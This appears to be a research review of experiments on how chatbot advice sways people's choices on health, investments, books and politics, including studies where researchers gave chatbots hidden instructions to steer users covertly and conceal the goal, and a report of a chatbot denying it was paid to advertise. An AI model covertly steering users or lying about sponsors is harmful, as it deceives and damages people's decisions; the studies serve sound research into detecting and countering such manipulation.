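Tests of newer systems have mostly not included human participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of emergency cases, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages written the way patients write, using newer models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concluded that part of the measured failure comes from the test format. Neither result shows what people would do after reading the advice.

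Veeva's registration record *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a trial in China that randomly assigns people to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or to a search engine, then compares their decisions with the guesses they first made without help. Those first guesses let the researchers separate people whom the chatbot corrected from people whom it misled, whereas Bean and colleagues could compare only group averages.

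### Investment advice and slant that nobody intended

Experiments on financial advice can offer real incentives without putting anyone in danger. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three such experiments, in which a total of 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than the professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

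Surveys about whom people trust may therefore underestimate how much they will follow a chatbot once they see its recommendation. The preference for ChatGPT weakened when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way. Merkle argues that these outcomes distracted people from the quality of the advice, since a good recommendation can lose money for a while.

The experiment by Choi and colleagues is more informative about hidden influence because it compares two AI recommendations. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. All of them made such choices for their own workplace pensions. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

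Half of the participants received a portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half one from GPT-4o. The researchers gave both models the same information about the products and did not instruct either to favour risk or safety. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 30% of the money into one very risky product. GPT-4o's portfolio put 5% into that product and twice as much as GPT-4 Turbo's into the two safest products. Participants saw only their own portfolio and knew that it came from an AI, but not which model.

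About 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For example, if one AI recommends 20% in shares and another recommends 70%, the recommendations differ by 50 points. If people who see the first end up with an average of 35% in shares and people who see the second end up with 53.5%, the averages differ by 18.5 points, which is 37% of 50. Because there were eleven products, the researchers drew a line from one recommended portfolio (0) to the other (1) and measured where each person's portfolio fell along it.

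Unlike the weight of advice, this measure excludes changes of mind unrelated to the advice, which people may make when they get a second chance to decide. Both groups got that chance, so the difference between them reflects the effect of receiving one recommendation instead of the other.

Some people ignored the advice, and most of the others followed it only in part. Eighty-one percent changed their portfolio, nearly all of them in the direction of the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. The product of these two figures is about 40%, close to the overall 37%. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

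The two models were versions of the same company's product, but their recommendations differed by 3.12 percentage points in expected yearly return. Between 28% and 40% of the differences in return and risk carried over into people's choices. As a result, the group that got the riskier advice ended up with roughly one percentage point more expected return, along with larger swings in value. The study found no detectable difference between the groups in return relative to risk, so neither was clearly better off.

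Even the same model gave different portfolios when asked repeatedly. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. An ordinary user who asks once could get a different one. The 37% might be lower for real savings, because people have more to lose and a pension provider's website does not show the AI's suggestion beside their own choice.

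### Sycophantic advice and political knowledge

An AI's answer can also lean differently depending on who is asking. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that advice from several AI models was more sycophantic than advice from people. In their follow-up experiments, sycophantic advice could make people less willing to treat the other person in a conflict considerately. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure could leave people less satisfied with their contact with other humans.

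A chatbot could tell two people on opposite sides of an argument that they were both right, and neither would see anything odd in their own answer. This makes sycophancy harder to notice than a bias towards one product, which stays the same when users compare answers.

It is less clear that sycophancy makes people more likely to act on advice. In the GPT-4o experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people did not follow advice noticeably more in conversations with more sycophancy overall. When the researchers later split sycophancy into several types, flattery was linked to more advice-following. That link could be due to chance, since they looked at several types, or to other differences between people who invite flattery and people who don't.

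The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed voters around the 2024 general election and also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people either talked to a chatbot about political issues or searched the internet. Talking to a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by about as much as searching did. This is evidence that ordinary chatbots do not leave people more misinformed than search does.

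It is much weaker evidence against slant. Someone who reads true facts that all favour a higher minimum wage may score better on a knowledge test and also become more supportive of raising it. To detect that, researchers would have to measure opinions as well as knowledge, and compare the effects of the answer with those of one containing a different selection of facts.

### When following advice does harm

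A person who follows advice may well be better off for it, even if the advice leans one way. Taha Choukhmane and co-authors simulated what would happen if people followed AI advice on saving and spending. According to MIT's Sloan business school, virtually everyone over 30 would build up a sizeable reserve. Stanford's business school reports that many of the simulated savers retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who had written the questions had less than $10,000 in savings.

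The advice in these simulations consistently leaned towards safe options such as savings accounts and government bonds. Of the responses, 83% mentioned keeping money easily available, although only 6% of users had brought this up. This slant is probably helpful for someone with no emergency fund, but a 30-year-old who already has one and is investing for retirement could miss out on decades of higher expected returns. Because the effect depends on the user's circumstances, neither the size of the slant nor the number of people who follow it measures harm.

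The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice completely every year. When the Korean savers changed anything, they moved about halfway toward the advice, and they only had to fill in a table, which is easier than actually saving the money.

Whether the advice does harm also depends on what people would have done without it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users did much worse than the models working alone. They did somewhat worse than the control group at naming conditions and about the same at deciding where to seek care. The control group is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to release a chatbot to people who already have a search engine. A doctor would be a more demanding comparison, but some people turn to a chatbot because they cannot reach or afford a doctor. Their alternative may be no advice at all, and this study doesn't show how they would do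 in that case, because people in the control group could use any source they liked.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of slant, because a chatbot differs from a doctor or a search engine in other ways, such as how clearly it explains things and whether it asks follow-up questions. The Korean experiment came closer because both groups got advice from an AI.

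## Experiments with AI advisers given a hidden goal

Researchers can isolate the effect of slanted advice by creating the slant themselves, so they know which way the answers lean. They add a line to a chatbot's system prompt telling it to favour one option, hide this from the participants, and compare their choices with those of another group. The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group, which in some experiments got no advice and in others talked to a neutral chatbot or read one-sided material.

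### Two index funds and one right answer

The best investment usually depends on the person, so it is hard to tell whether a saver steered by an AI adviser ended up worse off. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by using two index funds that follow the same market and differ only in their fees.

Suppose fund A charges €1 per purchase and takes 2% of the final value, while fund B charges €3 and takes 1%. If the market doesn't move, a saver who pays in €100 gets back (100 − 1) × 0.98 = €97.02 from A and (100 − 3) × 0.99 = €96.03 from B. If the market doubles, both figures double, so A is about 1% better whatever happens. With a payment of €300, B is ahead by €294.03 to €293.02. The funds are equal when

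(x − 1) × 0.98 = (x − 3) × 0.99

which gives x = 199. A is better for smaller payments and B for larger ones.

Bad advice is hard to spot here because an adviser can give a true reason for recommending either fund. A charges a third as much as B per purchase, and B charges half as much as A at the end. A saver who pays in €100 has to do the calculation to find out that B is the wrong choice. Experience won't reveal the mistake, because money in the worse fund still grows when the market rises.

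In the experiment, one fund charged 2 units of play money per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%, so they cost the same at a payment of about 66.7 units. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They first decided how much of their 100 units to pay in for each of six periods, then saw the fees and chose a fund. One group of 300 got no advice, and another 600 people talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the model to steer people subtly towards one of the funds, picked at random, and never to mention this. They gave it no arguments or persuasion tactics and limited its answers to three short sentences.

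Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

The 29.3 points understate the harm to someone who would otherwise have asked an honest chatbot. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. Honest advice would therefore probably have worked about as well as advice that happened to promote the better fund. After that advice, 87.2% of people chose correctly, compared with 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. By that comparison, steering people toward the worse fund lowered the share who chose correctly by 52.8 points.

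People who did well on their own were also easy to mislead. Among those who paid in enough to make the fund with the lower final fee the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the other fund. This group scored somewhat higher on financial literacy, but Greubel and colleagues suggest that some of them may have picked the lower management fee out of habit and so had no firm reason to resist a good-sounding argument. Among people who paid in less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, but between 74% and 86% did when a chatbot promoted the right fund.

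### Human advisers and a bank's own chatbot

The researchers also paired investors with human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they had to promote. Most of these advisers were ordinary Prolific participants, but 200 said they worked as financial advisers.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
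|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbot clearly had more influence than the lay advisers. Whether it had more influence than the professionals is less certain, because their group was small and the difference was not statistically significant when the advisers promoted the worse fund.

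Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of a chatbot that came from their bank. They told investors that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The bank's chatbot was as influential as the one that did not come from the bank. But the researchers did not say which fund would earn the bonus, and people can't easily correct for an adviser's interest if they don't know which choice benefits the adviser. A more specific disclosure might have worked better.

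It is unclear why the chatbot did better than people. Most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser, and both kinds mostly made arguments about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, without being told who had written them. AI advice averaged 6.22 and human advice 4.73. The ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence, and a model from another company gave similar results. But investors knew whether their adviser was an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better wording from that of the label.

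### Steered and neutral chatbots compared

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues compared chatbots given a hidden goal with a neutral one. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional problems. The financial problems were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

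Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a pre-order-only product with few or no reviews, a product that was over budget, and one with a low starting price but expensive subscription fees. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, exchanged at least ten messages with the chatbot and rated them again. Under its instructions, the steered chatbot earned 100 points for moving the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.

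In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the steered chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral chatbot, but the effect size in the results section matches 28.3%.

Steering increased harmful switches by about as much in the financial problems (33 points) as in the emotional ones (30 points), so Sabour and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that people are easier to sway on money. People made more harmful switches in the financial problems even with the neutral chatbot, perhaps because the purchases were harder to judge.

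This comparison is closest to what a user would face if an operator added a hidden instruction to an otherwise ordinary chatbot, but participants had nothing at stake because they were imagining being someone else. The researchers also decided which options counted as harmful. That is fairly easy to judge when a product goes over budget, but harder when someone withdraws from a friend, because they may have a good reason.

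### Policies, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these projects, with 10,101 people in nine studies. The studies covered public policy, investment and food supplements, each in the US, the UK and India, and all used Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

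- **Covert goal only:** a conversation with a model that had to argue for one side but had no instruction to manipulate.
- **Covert goal with manipulative tactics:** a conversation with a model that also had instructions to use specific tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Static cards:** no conversation, only a set of cards with short arguments to turn over.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could stake an extra $1 on their chosen mix of a stable and a risky fund. In the supplement studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

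The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or cards promoted. For people who already agreed or were neutral, they counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives percentages for flipped beliefs and money decisions, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

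| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal with manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to the campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked the bonus on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

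Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Of the card readers who started out preferring the other fund, 153 changed their preference and 282 did not, so the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. With the manipulative chatbot, 327 changed and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The ratio of the two odds is 3.44 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.51). The share of people who changed their preference was 35% among the card readers and 65% with the chatbot, so it less than doubled even though the odds more than tripled.

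The comparison group matters even more, because its cards were slanted too. Participants steered toward the risky fund read three arguments for it and three against the stable one. An odds ratio of 1 would therefore mean that slanted conversations worked as well as slanted cards, and both could still have worked very well. No group got neutral advice, so the study can't show how many of the 35% would have changed their minds without any slant. The odds ratio of 3.44 measures the advantage of conversation over cards, and the researchers suggest that some of that advantage may come from people understanding the funds better once they could ask questions.

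The effects on money were weaker than those on beliefs. Conversation had no detectable effect on donations or spending on supplements. It led more people to stake their bonus on an investment, but they staked it on whatever mix they had settled on, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence after talking the choice through.

On supplements, the chatbot with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. It strengthened the preference of 50% of people who were neutral or already leaned its way, compared with 58% for the cards (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.58 to 0.93). The chatbot with manipulative tactics was better than the cards at flipping preferences.

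This is weak evidence that people resist slanted health advice. The supplement cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with lines such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!", and they changed more minds than the cards on funds or policies. When the chatbot had only a covert goal, participants also rated it less knowledgeable on supplements (2.78 out of 5) than on funds (4.06) or policies (4.32). They found it more repetitive on supplements too. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. The chatbot might have changed more minds if it had been livelier, and its influence would have looked larger if the cards had been less persuasive.

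Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two. On policies and supplements, participants in India were more likely to act, for example by signing or spending, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Most research on AI persuasion has used American or British participants, so its results may not apply elsewhere.

### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

Akbulut and colleagues also had an AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the one with only a covert goal. Yet the two chatbots changed the policy views of about the same share of people.

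Individual cues did not reliably predict success either. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the chatbot disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

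Sabour and colleagues also found that giving their steered chatbot a list of established manipulation strategies made little difference. In financial cases, people switched to a harmful option 59.6% of the time with the list and 61.4% without it. The index-fund chatbot had no list of tactics. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative instructions did help to flip preferences between supplements and to strengthen preferences between funds. But most of the influence in these experiments seems to come from giving the model a goal. An operator needs no knowledge of psychology to do this, and a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the effect.

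### Open arguments about politics

The largest experiments on politics mostly test open persuasion. Before elections in the US, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly matched voters with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the US sample was 2,306 and that the researchers told the model to be respectful and fact-based.

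Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe this as roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and* that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

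A companion paper in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared 19 models in three experiments. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to fill the conversation with information, which moved opinions 2.26 points further than a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring messages to the person had only small effects. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* points out that both papers attribute the persuasion mainly to the large number of factual claims, not all of which were accurate.

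*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The same group's earlier work had found no significant difference between AI and such adverts.

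The choice of model also mattered. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points on average across issues, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Instructing the models to use information increased Claude's and Grok's effects but roughly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. So the strategy that worked best in the *Science* paper doesn't work for every model. All of these models now have successors, which need to be tested separately.

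These experiments show how well an AI can persuade people through open argument, but they don't measure the effect of slant that people don't notice. The voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate's health plan would lower their premiums, and gets an answer that omits one plan's main benefit, has no reason to be on guard. Such slant could therefore be more effective than open argument. It could also be less effective, because an adviser that has to seem balanced can't argue for one side for six minutes.

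It is also unclear how well changes in opinion predict actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people in the UK to sign real petitions. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, but the first experiment compared only 15 combinations and the second only eight, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two effects. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If this also applies to hidden slant, studies that measure only opinions will miss people who are persuaded to act on a view they already held.

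### Would the effects hold outside an experiment?

The products were invented, so participants knew only what the experiment showed them, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let them leave the browser window to look anything up. Real savers can search for a fund or ask a friend, so the experiments probably overstate how easily people change their minds about products they can check. The chatbot did change more minds about invented funds than about real policies. But the supplements were also invented, and the chatbot had little advantage over cards in promoting them. In another experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro found that chatbots steered people towards sponsored books.

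Paid volunteers may also assume the researchers want them to use the advice. This could inflate the effect of any adviser, but it doesn't explain why people followed chatbots more than paid human advisers on the same task, because participants had the same reason to please the researchers in both cases.

The conversations were also compulsory. People in the index-fund experiment had to send at least one message about a decision the researchers had chosen, and then decide immediately. Most sent only one, and the effect was still large, so long conversations don't seem to be necessary. In everyday use, people may forget the answer before it matters or never raise the subject, which probably helps explain why the covertly persuasive chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues had so little effect.

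Finally, very little money was at stake. Based on the fees and average returns in the index-fund experiment, picking the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, and hardly anyone would calculate carefully to save that. For someone who invested the full amount, the worse fund reduced the final value by about 2%, which would be €4,000 on a €200,000 pension. Many people would take more care with a pension, but they might still miss the mistake, because they would still see only two funds that each had one lower fee. Greubel and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which real investors, with no chatbot involved, bought index funds that cost more than near-identical alternatives.

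## Experiments on whether users notice steering and whether warnings help

Many people in the hidden-goal experiments chose what the chatbot promoted. The simplest way to test whether people notice such steering is to ask them afterwards if the chatbot seemed biased. Because some people will say yes about any chatbot, researchers learn more if they also ask which option it favoured and put the same questions to people whose chatbot was not steering.

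Suppose 30% of people with a steered chatbot report bias, and so do 20% of people with a neutral one. If 20% would have said yes in any case, the extra 10 points must come from the other 80%:

share who really noticed = (yes rate with steering − yes rate without) ÷ (1 − yes rate without)

Here that gives 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5%, well below the 30% who said yes. False alarms like these are common. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that 29.5% of people who had seen no "AI-generated" label later remembered seeing one.

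### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of whether users notice steering. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

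Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar for all five.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
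| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People who reported bias named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection accuracy was the share of those books that were sponsored, and everyone else scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so average detection accuracy was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). Most people didn't notice the steering, but those who did could usually say what it favoured.

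With the neutral-description group as the baseline, the formula above suggests that about 13% of people really noticed the persuading chatbot's steering, and about 4% did when it hid its intent. These figures may be slightly too low because sponsored books also came first in the baseline group, and a few people there may have noticed.

Labels and a warning made people more likely to report bias but had little effect on what they chose. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise). The warning may therefore have had a moderate benefit, but it probably did not halve the persuading chatbot's 34-point advantage over neutral descriptions, which would have required a 17-point fall. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot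 in January and the labelled one in February.

Even after a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, 60% of people reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have felt that openly declared promotion was not bias, in which case the detection rate understates how many people knew about the promotion.

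### The cost of hiding the intent

The chatbot that hid its intent was harder to notice partly because it did less persuading. The ordinary persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and it often added caveats to the other books or gave them perfunctory descriptions. The concealing chatbot wrote only 29 extra words, used fewer caveats and rarely gave perfunctory descriptions. Its advantage over neutral descriptions was 14 points, compared with 34 for the ordinary persuading chatbot, so hiding the intent reduced its influence by about 60%.

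Concealment is a poor choice for an operator that only wants sales. At least 38.9% of the ordinary persuading chatbot's users chose a sponsored book without reporting bias, which is the 61.2% who chose one minus the 22.3% who noticed the steering. For the concealing chatbot, the same calculation gives a minimum of 26.1%, and the true figure cannot be above 40.7%. Concealment makes more sense for an operator that would suffer if even a few customers complained, such as a bank or a pharmacy.

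These results may not carry over to choices about health, money or politics. A reader who picks a sponsored novel over a similar one loses very little, and these readers did not seem to care much about their choice. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between groups, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. It could equally mean that most people in every group were fairly indifferent. People choosing a medicine would probably be more careful, but they would also find it harder to judge the options for themselves, so the effect of steering could be smaller or larger.

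### Advertisements inside chatbot replies

People also miss steering because chatbots mention brands even when no advertiser has paid. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people spent about half an hour using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. For two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked product advertisements into its replies, choosing products to match the conversation and what it had inferred about the user. Half of these people also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an advertisement.

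About half of those who received the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four people clicked on it. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular, a sensible guess that no single reply could have disproved.

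Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so users can't rely on asking a chatbot about its sponsors.

In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it recorded ratings and people's own accounts of being influenced, not purchases, and each of its six groups had only about 30 people. The book experiment is much better evidence that promotion inside a conversation changes choices.

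According to Tang and Shin, Microsoft has run advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026, OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and said it would not let them alter the chatbot's replies.

If OpenAI keeps that promise, the result should be closer to the neutral-description chatbot in the book experiment, where sponsored books did only about 7 points better than chance. Users can't tell from the replies whether OpenAI is keeping it. The promise also covers only the content of replies, not which conversations may carry advertisements. A labelled advertisement for a painkiller beside an unaltered answer about back pain could still change what someone buys.

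### Noticing a political slant

People seem to notice political slant more often, but it is unclear whether noticing helps them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants discussed obscure subjects, such as a 1900 wildlife law, then divided a city budget among four services. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

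Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased. That is more than twice the share who noticed the persuading bookseller, perhaps because people expect bias in politics. The instructions were also crude. One, quoted by Petrova (2025) in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political*, was to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat". The 54% probably also includes some false alarms. Fisher and colleagues were interested only in bias that people missed, so their analysis did not use the neutral group's answers to this question.

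In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who recognised the chatbot's bias changed their views about as much as people who didn't. The researchers did not randomly assign who noticed, so awareness may still have given some protection. A chatbot that pushes harder in one conversation may change the user's mind more and also make its bias easier to spot. The people who noticed may therefore have faced a stronger push, and might have changed their views even more if they hadn't noticed. Fisher and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. To find out whether awareness protects people, researchers have to randomly assign who gets a warning.

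### Warnings before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI models can make honest mistakes, but can also be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a chatbot, which argued against their view if they had a clear one. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss 15 political questions.

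Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but this interval understates the uncertainty. When the researchers averaged the results in points, warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which would be about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two estimates weight the results differently, and some of the 8.4 points may not be due to persuasion, since the study had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation.

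Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This did not make the warning detectably more effective, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the effect of a warning depended on its content. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds. A general note that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this had no detectable effect. A message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party reduced persuasion by 23%. Adding facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the reduction to 28%. People who got this longer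 warning wrote more and argued back more.

Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. All of this was true, but the selection made the same company look biased in opposite directions. A slanted answer can also work this way, by selecting true facts. The resistance was not clearly good for people, because the chatbot had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus, so suspicion mostly helped people keep beliefs that economists consider wrong.

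Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of notice in an experiment where 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. People moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added almost no information, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

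A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This group moved only 6.3 points. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have mattered more than learning its position.

Teaching people how AI models work may help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people either play through a tutorial based on a simplified version of a model's training or watch a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without giving a cause, or promoted a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The interval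 is wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, and the study was too small to support strong conclusions about each task separately.

### Why warnings worked better for opinions than for books

| Study | What people learned beforehand | Decision | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry labels | Choosing an e-book | 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |
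| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | Opinion on a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI, and these are its instructions | Opinion on a policy | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased | Belief about the economy | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Belief about the economy | Cut by 23–28% |
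| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can be instructed to persuade | Political opinion | Cut by 48% |

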